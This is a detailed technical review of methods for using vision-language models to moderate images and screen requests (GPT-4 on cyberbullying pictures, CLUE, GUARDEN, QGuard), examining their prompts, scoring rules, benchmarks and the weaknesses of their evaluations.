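GPT-4 caught about 20 of the 1,000 bullying pictures and wrongly flagged about 10 of the 1,000 others. Its accuracy was 0.50 because it answered "no" to almost every picture. Random guessing would have had about the same accuracy but caught about half of the bullying pictures.

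Poor image recognition can't explain this, because the same model caught 92% with the structured prompt. The more likely explanation is that GPT-4 and the crowd workers applied different definitions of "cyberbullying". For example, the workers tended to label pictures of a stranger raising a middle finger at the camera as bullying. But such pictures don't show a victim or a message sent to one, and the researchers found them by keyword search rather than in real cases of bullying, so "no" is a defensible answer.

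The added definition describes content used to "harass, threaten, embarrass, or target another person". A picture doesn't show whether someone has used it that way, so the definition may have reinforced GPT-4's narrow reading. Mu and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4's interpretation of the definition didn't match the labels.

A different question can produce the opposite error. Yerukola and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a later model, how offensive a pictured gesture was in a given country. It recognised 87% of the offensive gestures but correctly labelled only 42% of the inoffensive ones. The models and pictures differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it makes it unlikely that a general tendency to label gestures inoffensive caused GPT-4's near-zero recall.

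The position of the question may also have affected the results. The plain prompt refers to "the following image", which suggests that the question came before the picture, while the final question in the structured prompt appears to come after it. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) found that putting the question first made four of five VLMs less accurate. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 8.1 points on one benchmark, and the older LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything. GPT-4 was biased towards "no", so question position is only a possible contributor, but a fair test would use the same layout for both prompts.

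### The trained classifier's scores

The structured prompt's recall of 0.92 is lower than the trained classifier's 0.97, but the two were probably measured on different pictures. Vishwamitra and colleagues had reported 93.36% accuracy, 94.27% precision and 96.93% recall for their classifier on a fifth of the full collection, and the newer paper's figures for the classifier match these after rounding. If the classifier had been tested on 1,000 pictures of each kind, that precision and recall would have given an accuracy of about 0.95, not 0.93.

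The original figures also look inconsistent. Only 24% of the collection is bullying, so the reported precision and recall would imply an accuracy of nearly 98%, but the reported accuracy is about 93%. The figures fit much better if precision and recall describe the harmless class. Of 1,000 typical pictures, 756 would be harmless, and the classifier would label 733 of them as harmless. At 94.27% precision, it would label 777 pictures as harmless in total, including 44 or 45 that were bullying. Accuracy would then be about 93%, and the classifier would have caught only about 82% of the 244 bullying pictures. If so, GPT-4's recall was higher than the classifier's.

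### What changed besides the questions

Unlike the plain question, the structured prompt names the five factors, adds ten examples with explanations, includes the second look, and makes GPT-4 write its answers before the verdict. Any of these could have shown GPT-4 what the crowd workers counted as bullying.

Mu and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.55 and 0.95 to structured reasoning, since the 0.55 prompt also had ten examples. But those examples had only labels, so the model wasn't told whether a picture was marked "cyberbullying" because of the gesture, the smile or the pose. The examples in the structured prompt include this explanation.

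The factors also carry information from the test labels. Vishwamitra and colleagues identified them by comparing bullying and harmless pictures across the whole collection, and Mu and colleagues drew their 2,000 test pictures from the same collection. This is less serious than training on the test set, but it gave the prompt that used the factors an advantage over the plain question.

The study lacks a control that uses the structured prompt without the written answers. GPT-4 would get the same five factors, the same ten explained examples and the same instruction to check the hands carefully, but would have to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. If accuracy stayed near 0.95, answering step by step would have contributed little. To test whether separate queries help, the researchers would also need to send the five questions one at a time and combine the answers.

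Ouyang, Jaidka and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Meme Detection through Context-Sensitive Prompting and Fine-Grained Labeling (Student Abstract)*, ran a cleaner test of written criteria. They gave InternVL2, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters, either a plain question about hateful memes or detailed definitions of the kinds of hate. With the definitions, accuracy rose only from 61.5% to 62.5%, and recall from 40% to 47%. These gains are much smaller than the gain on bullying pictures, but they don't show that criteria were unimportant for the bullying pictures. With the plain question, the model already caught 40% of the hateful memes, so its answers were much closer to the labels to begin with and there was less for the definitions to correct.

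### Five answers in one context

Mu and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-4 answers the five questions better together or apart. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from UGCG-Guard's) compared the two approaches on 22 open VLMs, using ordinary questions about pictures rather than moderation questions. On a benchmark with up to 16 questions per picture, 14 of the models averaged 62.8% when asked one question at a time and 60.2% when asked them all in one prompt. On another benchmark, with five questions per picture, the averages were 64.3% one at a time and 64.4% together.

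Those averages don't show how many individual answers changed. On the 16-question test, asking everything together corrected between 15% and 30% of each model's wrong answers. It also made some right answers wrong, about 5% of them on the strongest model and 31% on the weakest.

The corrections come partly from information about the scene that a model picks up while reading an earlier question, which helps it find the right part of the picture for a later one. When Guo, Huang and colleagues kept models from using the image while processing the earlier questions, but left the text of those questions in place, accuracy fell in all 14 models, by 1.8 points on average. Some of the harm from asking the questions together happens later, when the model writes an answer with all the other questions still in the prompt.

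A question about body pose may thus help GPT-4 find the hands. Putting five questions in one prompt probably lowers a strong model's accuracy on each only slightly. However, the experiment didn't include a final verdict based on the earlier answers, and one wrong answer about a gesture could do the most harm there.

### Later prompts of the same kind

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the five-factor prompt on a current model. The closest work on bullying is Catalano, Chezzi and colleagues' *Multimodal Cyberbullying Detection on Social Media Using LLMs* (2026). Their prompt defines four kinds of abuse, and the model, Gemma 3, scores each picture or video on all four. They tested it on only 23 items and didn't try a plain yes-or-no question. They chose Gemma 3 partly because several other models often refused to analyse abusive pictures.

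When all the questions share one prompt, a single refusal loses every answer. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, gave GPT-4o mini a five-step prompt that covered the image, the text, their combined meaning, a confidence score and a verdict. By their count, it refused 144 of 487 memes. Their results table shows 113 of 125 hateful memes caught and 104 of 362 others wrongly flagged. The table supposedly leaves out refusals but adds up to all 487 memes, so the exact rates are doubtful. Still, the errors were mostly false alarms, unlike those of the bullying prompt, so a five-step structure doesn't guarantee high precision.

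Bueno, Hirlimann and Kasneci (2026), in *MemeScouts@LT-EDI 2026*, compared a direct question with many narrow ones on a recent model, Qwen3-VL-30B. The task was to classify memes as homophobic, transphobic or neither. They asked 59 questions about each meme in separate queries and trained a conventional classifier to turn the answers into a label. On the English memes, the average F1 over the three classes was 0.77 when the model labelled the memes directly, 0.67 when it could reason first, and 0.85 with the 59 questions.

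However, the classifier was trained on 560 labelled English memes, while the direct prompts used none. This training could explain much of the difference, because it lets the system adapt to the annotators' idea of hate and ignore questions that Qwen answers badly. Raising the number of questions to 89 left the English score at 0.85. When Bueno and colleagues cut the 89 questions to 33 for the Hindi memes, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.67.

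## CLUE: turning each safety rule into a chain of simple conditions

Bueno and colleagues needed 560 labelled memes to learn how to combine the answers to their questions. CLUE needs no labelled images, because it takes the logic from the wording of each rule. The name comes from "Constitutional MLLM Judge", where the constitution is the list of safety rules and an MLLM (multimodal large language model) is a VLM. Wang and colleagues, from Meta and Rutgers University, presented CLUE at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025.

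CLUE takes an image and a list of rules, and returns a verdict and the rules that the image breaks. It checks the rules one at a time and reports a violation only if all of a rule's conditions hold. It labels the image unsafe if it finds at least one violation.

### Rewriting vague rules

Before CLUE checks any images, a language model scores each rule from 1 to 10 for objectivity and keeps revising any rule that scores below 9. One original rule banned pictures of people in swimwear or underwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way", and scored 6. The revised rule bans these pictures if the legs are more than 90 degrees apart, and scored 9. Users can change the angle.

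Rewriting this rule raised accuracy from 74% to 98%. Wang and colleagues give a before-and-after comparison only for this rule. An angle is easier to judge than suggestiveness, but the new rule bans different pictures. A swimmer stretching beside a pool may break it, while a deliberately sexual pose at 80 degrees does not. The 98% therefore doesn't measure how well the new rule serves the old rule's purpose.

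The objectivity scores are also rough. The rule against showing someone in a shower or bath has the same wording in both lists, but it scored 10 in the original list and 9 in the rewritten one.

### Skipping irrelevant rules

The constitution has 14 rules, most of which are irrelevant to any given image. CLUE filters them with CLIP, a small model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, so that an image and a matching caption get similar lists. CLUE keeps only the rules whose similarity to the image (the cosine of the angle between the two lists) is above 0.22.

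This filter removes 67% of the rules, leaving between four and five per image on average. It keeps 96.6% of the rules that the images break. No later step can recover the other 3.4%, although CLUE may still flag the image under a different rule. Wang and colleagues also tried LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts, which removed 73.7% of the rules and lost 1.7% of the true violations.

### The chain for "imminent death"

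One rule bans pictures of people or animals with visible, bloody injuries that indicate imminent death. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model, splits it into a precondition chain:

(people are visible OR animals are visible) AND the body has visible, bloody injuries AND the injuries seem to cause imminent death

The prompt for this step contains two worked examples of rules and their conditions. Llama splits each rule once, and CLUE reuses the stored chain for every image.

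CLUE splits rules because a VLM may get a long rule wrong but judge its parts correctly. Wang and colleagues show a hand-picked image for which GPT-4o gave the wrong verdict on a whole rule in all ten attempts but answered correctly about one of its conditions. Using fixed logic also means the model doesn't have to combine the conditions itself, which *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) found that current models often fail to do.

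In the published algorithm, an image violates a rule only if it meets every condition on the rule's list. "People or animals" counts as one condition. If any condition is wrongly judged "not met", the algorithm misses the violation.

### Two corrections to the yes-probability

For each condition, CLUE sends the VLM a question of the form "Is the following content visible via this image?" and computes the yes-probability. This is quick because the model generates only one token.

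However, the bias towards "No" on rare events makes a threshold of 0.5 unreliable. When checking whether injuries indicated imminent death, InternVL2-76B gave "Yes" a probability below 0.5 for a large share of the images that did show such injuries.

CLUE therefore compares each score with the score for the same question without the image. The no-image score depends only on the question, so CLUE can store it and reuse it for every image.

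The other bias comes from the rest of the picture. In one example, InternVL2-8B wrongly judged that an animal's throat was slit because there was blood on the ground and on the animal's legs. CLUE uses an object detector, OWLv2, to find the central object of the condition, here the throat, then removes that region and scores the picture again. A large fall in the score means the evidence was in the throat, but if the score barely changes, the model was probably reacting to something else.

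CLUE uses this comparison only if the detector's confidence is above a low threshold of 0.05. If the detected object covers less than 1% of the image, CLUE zooms in and scores the enlarged region instead of the whole image, which helps with details such as a mouth.

### Met, not met or unclear

Let $s$ be the yes-probability with the image, $s_0$ the one without it, and $s_-$ the one with the central object removed. CLUE makes these checks in order:

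$$\text{not met if } s - s_0 < -0.3\,s_0$$

$$\text{met if } s - s_0 > 0.8\,(1 - s_0)$$

$$\text{met if } s - s_- > 0.6$$

If none of them applies, the condition goes to chain-of-thought reasoning. With a no-image score of 0.2, the first cut-off is 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14 and the second is 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.84.

| Score with the image, when the no-image score is 0.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Not met |
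| 0.14 to 0.60 | Reason further |
| 0.60 to 0.84 | Met if removing the central object lowers the score by more than 0.6, otherwise reason further |
| Above 0.84 | Met |

The central-object test requires a score to fall by more than 0.6, so it can't help when the score starts at 0.60 or less. Suppose a picture scores 0.75 on the throat condition. If the score drops to 0.05 with the throat removed from the picture, the condition is met. If it only drops to 0.65, CLUE has the model write out its reasoning.

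The cut-off for "met" hardly depends on the no-image score, since it always lies between 0.8 and 1. The cut-off for "not met" varies much more. It is 0.14 when the no-image score is 0.2 and 0.49 when that score is 0.7. A picture that scores 0.4 on an unlikely-sounding condition would fail an ordinary threshold of 0.5, but CLUE would examine it further. So the no-image correction mainly stops CLUE from rejecting a condition too quickly.

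The order of the checks weakens the central-object correction. The test can confirm an uncertain "yes", but CLUE accepts a confident one without running it. For example, if blood on the ground raises the throat score to 0.9, CLUE skips the test that might have exposed the mistake.

### Results on about 1,400 generated images

Wang and colleagues found no public collection of images labelled under objective rules, so they made one called OS Bench. For each of the 14 rules, they used an image generator to produce 40 to 60 pictures that break the rule and an equal number of borderline pictures that don't. For the "imminent death" rule, the borderline pictures include one of a man with a scraped knee on a park bench. After the researchers filtered out poor images, about 700 unsafe and 700 safe ones remained.

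CLUE's two baselines, the bare question about public viewing and the single prompt with the whole policy, each had two versions. One asked for a direct "Yes" or "No", and the other told the model to think step by step. The table gives accuracy.

| Model | Bare question, direct | Bare question, CoT | Whole policy, direct | Whole policy, CoT | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 74.4% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 62.2% | 86.3% |
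| InternVL2-8B | 57.6% | 69.5% | 65.9% | 65.0% | 87.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 75.1% | 65.5% | 66.6% | 62.5% | 86.2% |
| InternVL2-76B | 71.8% | 70.9% | 85.5% | 82.2% | 94.8% |

CoT lowered accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, though by only 0.9 points, or about 13 images, in two of them. The exception was InternVL2-8B with the bare question. Its direct answers caught only 15.5% of the unsafe images, so it had a lot of room to improve.

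Accuracy hides how the errors changed. The two classes are about equal in size, so the false-positive rate can be worked out as 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy. These are the results for the whole policy:

| Model | Direct: recall / false positives | CoT: recall / false positives | CLUE: recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37% / under 1% | 26% / 1% | 89% / 16% |
| InternVL2-8B | 32% / under 1% | 47% / 17% | 91% / 16% |
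| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 80% / 47% | 26% / 1% | 94% / 21% |
| InternVL2-76B | 80% / 9% | 75% / 11% | 96% / 6% |

With chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, LLaVA went from flagging nearly half of the safe images to flagging almost nothing, while InternVL2-8B flagged more images than before. In both cases, CoT mostly changed how readily the model answered "Yes", and a different threshold might have undone much of the damage. This explanation fits InternVL2-76B less well, because it both missed more unsafe images and flagged more safe ones.

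CLUE reduced both kinds of error on LLaVA and InternVL2-76B. On the two smaller models it caught far more unsafe images but also flagged 16% of the safe ones, compared with under 1% for the single prompt. The single prompt was judged only by its "Yes" or "No", without an adjustable threshold, and lowering one would also have raised its recall at the cost of more false alarms. How much of CLUE's lead would have survived is unknown. (The safe images are borderline on purpose, so CLUE should flag a smaller share of ordinary uploads.)

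Wang and colleagues also ran four safety detectors, which scored between 60% and 63%. They had been trained on other policies, so their low scores mainly show that a fixed classifier doesn't transfer well to new rules. CLUE adapted better to a policy change. With two rules altered and one added, its F1 on InternVL2-8B fell from 0.879 to 0.872.

### Most of the gain depends on the scoring

The ablations remove one part of CLUE at a time. Only the test of splitting used a second model.

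| Version | InternVL2-8B accuracy | LLaVA-v1.6-34B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policy in one prompt, direct | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| CLUE without bias-corrected scoring | 66.6% | not given |
| CLUE without escalation to reasoning | 82.5% | not given |
| CLUE without splitting rules into conditions | 82.7% | 82.2% |
| Full CLUE | 87.4% | 86.2% |

Splitting the rules adds 4 to 5 points, escalating to reasoning adds about 5, and bias-corrected scoring adds about 21. The sum exceeds CLUE's 21.5-point lead over the single prompt on InternVL2-8B because the parts depend on one another.

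The version without corrected scoring still had separate rules and conditions, but it did less than a point better than the single prompt. On this model, asking many narrow questions barely helped until the thresholds suited the questions.

Wang and colleagues don't say what replaced the corrected scoring in this test. If it was a plain threshold of 0.5, there would have been no uncertain middle range and no cases to escalate to reasoning, so the 21 points would include some of the benefit of reasoning. Most of the effect must still come from the scoring, since CLUE reached 82.5% without reasoning.

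The experiments also don't test the single prompt with the corrected scoring. This baseline would have been easy to add by scoring the whole-policy question with and without the image and setting the cut-offs in the same way. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 21-point gain a single question could also have achieved.

The ablation of splitting is fairer, because both versions check one rule at a time and use the same scoring. The recall and false-positive rates given here are rough estimates from the published accuracy and F1. On InternVL2-8B, splitting raised recall from about 80% to 91% and left the false-positive rate almost unchanged, at 15% to 16%. On LLaVA, it lowered the false-positive rate from about 28% to 21% and barely changed recall. Splitting therefore reduced one kind of error on each model without much increase in the other. It also required extra queries, and nobody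 tested whether several rewordings of the unsplit rule would have done as well.

The central-object correction made little difference. It raised recall from 90.5% to 91.2%, a gain of about five images, and reduced the number of conditions sent to reasoning from 1.32 to 1.16 per image.

### Reasoning helps when the question is narrow

Chain-of-thought reasoning usually lowered accuracy when the model had to judge the whole image, but it helped as the last step of CLUE, where the model applies it only to the doubtful conditions, one at a time. According to Wang and colleagues, this step raised InternVL2-8B's precision from 76.2% to 84.9%.

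With classes of equal size, those figures imply that reasoning cut the false-positive rate from about 30% to 16% and lowered recall from about 95% to 91%. The version without reasoning evidently treated most doubtful conditions as met. A stricter default would have produced fewer false positives even without reasoning, so some of the 5-point gain may depend on the choice of default.

Wang and colleagues say that only 3.2% of conditions go to reasoning. At 1.16 such conditions per image, the total would be about 36 conditions per image, which is roughly what all 14 rules would contain. If the 3.2% does count conditions from rules that CLIP had already removed, closer to 10% of the conditions CLUE checked went on to reasoning.

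### The rules that gained most

Splitting a rule should help most when the rule is long. Wang and colleagues use the "imminent death" rule as their main illustration of splitting, but InternVL2-76B already made no errors on that rule with the whole policy in one prompt.

| Rule | Whole policy, direct | CLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing with teeth exposed | 54.4% | 96.7% |
| Kneeling with an open mouth | 66.0% | 91.0% |
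| Legs more than 90 degrees apart in swimwear or underwear | 78.0% | 98.0% |
| Body or clothes on fire or charred | 88.2% | 93.6% |
| Internal organs visible | 100% | 100% |
| Injuries that indicate imminent death | 100% | 96.3% |
| Partially decayed body | 95.0% | 87.5% |

CLUE was more accurate on nine of the 14 rules, equally accurate on two and less accurate on three. The bare question, which contains no rules, also scored 100% on "imminent death", so the model evidently recognises gore without being given a rule.

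CLUE gained most where the verdict depends on a small detail that few people would consider unsafe, such as visible teeth in a kiss. With the whole policy in one prompt, the model caught only about 9% of pictures of such kisses. It may have missed the teeth or failed to apply this unusual rule among 13 others. CLUE addresses both problems because it checks each rule separately and can enlarge the mouth area of the image, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more.

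### Running time

| Model | Hardware | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 1 Nvidia A100 | 22 seconds |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 1 Nvidia A100 | 43 seconds |
| InternVL2-76B | 4 Nvidia A100s | 102 seconds |

At 102 seconds per image, four of these processors together would get through about 850 images a day. Processing images in batches could raise that number, but CLUE in this form is far too slow to check every upload on a large social network. On InternVL2-8B, reasoning accounts for only a quarter of the time, and an image still takes 16.7 seconds without it.

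Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CLUE is slower than a single query. They suggest using it to label training images for a smaller model, which would then classify images in one step, and add that CLUE costs much less than human labelling. This is a sensible use for a slow system, but they give no results for a model trained this way. The smaller model would also be trained on CLUE's mistakes. With InternVL2-8B as the labeller, about one in six borderline safe images would be mislabelled.

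### Images made from the rules

An image generator made the test images from prompts worded almost the same as CLUE's questions. One prompt described a dog with "visible, bloody injuries that indicate imminent death based on the severity". This is the rule's wording, and CLUE's conditions repeat most of it. The researchers then removed images that matched their prompts poorly. Real uploads include blurred, cropped and ambiguous pictures that nobody made to illustrate a rule. The CLIP filter may be especially inaccurate on these, because it depends on a close match between picture and text.

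The four models also date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model may need less help with a long policy. InternVL2-76B already seemed to need less, since it gained 9 points from CLUE while the three smaller models gained between 18 and 22.

### CLUE on 2026 models

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, rebuilt CLUE with newer models. GPT-5.4 rewrote and split the rules, and Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, judged the images. Their benchmark covers food hygiene, construction sites, social media content and advertising, with rules from real codes such as the New York City Building Code. Its images are also synthetic, but most of the cases they are based on come from public records of inspections and rulings. For food, construction and advertising, the researchers made difficult safe images by editing the violations out of unsafe ones.

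The table gives F1, counting a violation as found only if the system names the right rule.

| Rules | Single prompt, Gemma 4 26B | CLUE, Gemma 4 26B | Single prompt, GPT-5.4-mini | CLUE, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food hygiene | 0.454 | 0.717 | 0.397 | 0.643 |
| Construction sites | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.709 |
| Social media content | 0.266 | 0.579 | 0.289 | 0.635 |
| Advertising | 0.571 | 0.442 | 0.446 | 0.389 |

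CLUE is clearly better on food and social media content and worse on advertising. On construction sites, it ties with GPT-5.4-mini but does worse with Gemma because it raises more false alarms. Gemma's recall rose from 72% to 87%, but the published figures imply that its precision fell from about 87% to 62%.

Kim and colleagues compared CLUE with their own system, GUARDEN, which had the highest F1 in all four areas. They may have put less effort into tuning CLUE. They did not use corrected scoring for the single prompt either, so this comparison has the same gap as the original one.

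A stronger model without CLUE can sometimes outperform a weaker model with it. With one prompt, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored higher than CLUE on Gemma for food (0.757), construction (0.814) and advertising (0.703). But it scored only 0.391 on social media content, the use closest to CLUE's original purpose, compared with 0.579 for CLUE.

CLUE also ran two tests on outside data. On the test set of LlavaGuard, an image safety model, its method raised Gemma's F1 from 0.577 to 0.708. On pictures with harmful text written into them, using the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method's accuracy was 48.1%, slightly worse than guessing. It flagged harmless pictures about as often as harmful ones.

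### When the chain leaves something out

The advertising results cast doubt on how well CLUE handles complicated rules. On the simplest third of the advertising rules, CLUE scored 0.785 and the single prompt scored 0.513. On the most complex third, CLUE fell to 0.271 while the single prompt rose to 0.671. This reversal did not appear in the other three areas. Kim and colleagues fitted their measure of complexity partly to how badly the tested methods did on each rule, so some of CLUE's drop comes from the measure itself, but that can't explain why the single prompt did better on the complex rules.

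Exceptions are a likely cause, because CLUE's chains use AND and OR, while many advertising rules contain an "unless". For example, the British code prohibits gambling advertisements that appeal strongly to children unless the advertiser has taken steps to limit that appeal. GUARDEN's chains include NOT, and a second model checks how each rule was split and sends the split back if something is wrong.

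In one ablation, Kim and colleagues kept these improved chains but turned off GUARDEN's detailed map of the objects in the scene, so Gemma judged each condition directly from the picture. F1 was 0.759 on food, 0.805 on construction, 0.647 on social media content and 0.534 on advertising. These scores are higher than CLUE's in every area and higher than the single prompt's in every area except advertising. This is better evidence for splitting rules than CLUE's own results because it doesn't depend on the two bias corrections, but it still doesn't separate the benefit of splitting from the benefit of the extra queries.

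GUARDEN's F1 on the rule against undisclosed advertising was 0.013 because the chain lacked one condition about when the rule applies. Adding the condition raised F1 to 1.000. Most of the errors that Kim and colleagues found in the advertising chains were less severe, and 86% involved vague terms such as "large" or "many", which CLUE's rewriting step is meant to remove.

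## QGuard: combining the answers to 35 parallel questions

CLUE joins its conditions with AND and OR, so one wrong answer can change the verdict. *QGuard* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) asks a VLM 35 yes-or-no questions in separate queries and combines the yes-probabilities in a graph instead of using strict logic, so a single wrong answer usually moves the score only slightly.

QGuard also has a different task from CLUE and UGCG-Guard. It screens requests to an AI model, either text alone or text with an image, to block the harmful ones. In one of the paper's examples, the image contains the name of an activity, and the text asks for the steps to perform it. The text looks harmless, and a social network might have no reason to remove the image, but together they can be a request for help with a crime.

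### Four groups of questions

GPT-4o drafted the questions, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept the most relevant. The "General Toxic" group has five questions, and "Toxic Prompt", "Core Harmfulness Detection" and "Additional Nuanced Questions" have ten each. The questions range from broad ones, such as whether the text is likely to cause harm or distress, to narrow ones, such as whether the request involves chemical weapons or drug manufacturing.

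The main experiments used InternVL-2.5 4B, a small open VLM with no special training for moderation. In each query, QGuard places one question in front of the request and computes the yes-probability, without CLUE's correction for questions that lean towards "No". No query depends on another, so all 35 can run at the same time.

The separate answers give an operator some idea of why QGuard flagged a request. For "how to manipulate someone into being a slave", the yes-probability was 0.93 on a question about promoting hatred and 0.16 on one about weapons and drugs. For "How old are you?", both were below 0.02.

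### From 35 answers to one risk score

The graph has a node for each question and each group. Three kinds of edge connect them:

- from a question to its group, with the yes-probability as the weight
- between two questions in the same group, with a weight of 0.3
- between two groups, with a weight of 1.0

QGuard then runs PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages, which gives a node a high value if other high-value nodes point to it:

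$$PR(v) = (1 - d) + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_z w_{uz}}\, PR(u)$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. In each round, every node gets 0.15 and passes on 85% of its value, divided among its outgoing edges in proportion to their weights. The algorithm repeats this until the values settle.

The risk score multiplies each node's value by the total weight of its outgoing edges and adds up the results:

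$$R = \sum_n PR(n) \sum_m w_{nm}$$

QGuard flags the request if $R$ is above a threshold.

Suppose group A (illegal activity) has two questions, with yes-probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and group B (hate speech) has one, with a yes-probability of 0.1. The edges between questions and between groups run in both directions.

| Node | Outgoing edges | Total weight | PageRank | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
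| Question 1 | 0.9 to A, 0.3 to question 2 | 1.2 | 0.235 | 0.28 |
| Question 2 | 0.3 to A, 0.3 to question 1 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.12 |
| Question 3 | 0.1 to B | 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.02 |
| Group A | 1.0 to B | 1.0 | 2.237 | 2.24 |
| Group B | 1.0 to A | 1.0 | 2.179 | 2.18 |

Question 1's value, for example, is 0.15 plus 85% of half of question 2's value: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.200 = 0.235. The risk score is 4.83. A harmless request with a yes-probability of 0.1 on all three questions would score 4.37.

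Most of both scores comes from the two groups, which pass their value back and forth regardless of the answers. The scale therefore has no natural midpoint, and someone has to choose the threshold using labelled requests. A threshold of 4.6 would separate these two requests. The plain averages of their answers, 0.43 and 0.10, would also separate them with a threshold of 0.25, though not with one of 0.5.

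The full graph doesn't contain much knowledge about harm either, because the researchers set the weights of 0.3 and 1.0 by hand and used the same values for every pair. *R²-Guard* (2024), an earlier guard for text, makes more use of its graph, which encodes rules about how the safety categories relate to one another and to the final verdict.

QGuard's graph gives some questions more influence than others, apparently by accident. With edges in both directions, the printed formulas give a risk of 99 if all 35 yes-probabilities are 0 and about 124 if they are all 1. The five "General Toxic" answers together account for 7.9 points of that range, while each other group of ten answers accounts for 5.8. A "General Toxic" question therefore counts nearly three times as much as a question in another group, only because its group is smaller.

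### The test on requests with images

Lee and colleagues combined 1,680 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of attacks on VLMs, with 2,001 harmless ones from MMInstruct, a set of ordinary captioning and question-answering tasks. They compared QGuard with asking the same model a single question and with using Llama Guard 3 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter safety model from Meta.

| Method | Threshold | F1 |
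|---|---|---|
| Single question, InternVL-2.5 4B | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Flagging every request (derived) | none | 0.63 |
| QGuard, InternVL-2.5 4B | fitted to the dataset | 0.81 |

The third row, which is not from the paper, shows the result of flagging every request. This would catch all 1,680 harmful requests at a precision of 1,680 / 3,681, or 46%, which gives an F1 of 0.63. Both baselines scored lower.

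Lee and colleagues chose QGuard's threshold separately for each dataset to get the best performance, but left the single question's threshold at 0.5. If they had fitted both, the single question's F1 would have been at least 0.63, because a threshold of zero flags everything and gives that score. That would have closed at least 65% of the gap between the single question's 0.28 and QGuard's 0.81. The 35 questions and the graph can therefore account for at most 0.18 of the difference, and for less if the single question's yes-probability separates harmful from harmless requests at all.

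The single question's wording may also have put it at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues give it as "Is the prompt below harmful?", which doesn't mention an image. Their example of a QGuard question for requests with images asks about the text "along with the associated image". In MM-SafetyBench, the harmful part is often in the image, so a model that judged only the text would miss it.

Another problem is that the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. A request for step-by-step instructions about an activity named in an image looks very different from a request for a caption, even if the activity is harmless, such as baking bread. QGuard wasn't trained on either collection, but a question that tends to get a "yes" for any request for instructions would still help to separate the two collections. A better test would include harmless requests in the same format as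 the harmful ones.

QGuard caught only 23% of the requests for financial advice, which MM-SafetyBench counts as harmful. Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 8% of them and none of the requests about government decisions. A model can reasonably answer "no" when asked whether a question about investments is toxic or hateful, so these low rates seem to come more from criteria that don't cover such requests than from a failure to understand them.

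Llama Guard is also a fairly weak baseline by current standards. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that uses the internal representations of the model it protects. On a different set of multimodal tests, that guard's average F1 for requests was 0.741, compared with 0.474 for the newer Llama Guard 4.

### Averaging the same answers

On text requests, Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler aggregation rule, which averages all the yes-probabilities and flags a request if the average is above 0.5. ToxicChat contains real requests from chatbot users, and WildGuardMix is a larger safety collection. These are the F1 scores with InternVL-2.5 4B:

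| Method | Threshold | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Average of all questions | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Graph | fitted to each dataset | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Asking more questions made the results worse under one rule for combining the answers and better under the other. The number of questions is therefore a poor predictor of how well a system will work unless the rule is also known.

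The average probably did badly because a harmful request is usually harmful in only one or two ways. A request for instructions to make a drug may get a high yes-probability on the drug question and low ones on the questions about hatred, threats and insults. To average above 0.5, a request has to get high probabilities on about half of the questions. Adding narrow questions makes this worse, because the answer to each one is likely to be "no".

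A lower threshold could correct much of this, as in the toy example. Lee and colleagues take the table as evidence for the graph, but the last two rows differ in both the aggregation rule and the threshold. The average might well match the graph if its threshold were fitted too.

The QGuard paper does report one measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The graph's AUC was 0.96 on ToxicChat and 0.89 on WildGuardMix. These are good results, but the paper doesn't give the AUC for the average or the single question. Including those would have made the comparison fair with almost no extra work.

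The ToxicChat result is also uncertain because Lee and colleagues report two different F1 scores. Their tables give 0.75, but they describe a peak of about 0.68 in their plot of F1 against the threshold. If 0.68 is right, the graph did worse than the single question even with a fitted threshold. On WildGuardMix, the peak is higher than the score in the table (about 0.82 against 0.80), so the plots and tables may come from different versions of the system.

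The gain over the single question also varied with the model and the dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, QGuard raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.53 on ToxicChat and from 0.70 to 0.79 on WildGuardMix. With InternVL, the largest gain on text was on HarmBench, where F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.63.

### What a fitted threshold would show

Lee and colleagues call QGuard "zero-shot" because it needs no training, but choosing a threshold for each dataset still requires labelled requests. They acknowledge that this could make the method harder to use on new data. If they chose the threshold on the same requests they used for testing, the published scores are somewhat too high.

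A fair test would fit a threshold in the same way for the single question, the average and the graph, then compare all three on requests not used for fitting. If the average did as well as the graph, PageRank would be unnecessary. If the single question did as well too, the other 34 queries would also be unnecessary. If both multi-question methods still did better than the single question, the list of questions would be useful, but they would also have to be compared with a single prompt containing all 35 criteria to tell whether the benefit came from asking them separately.

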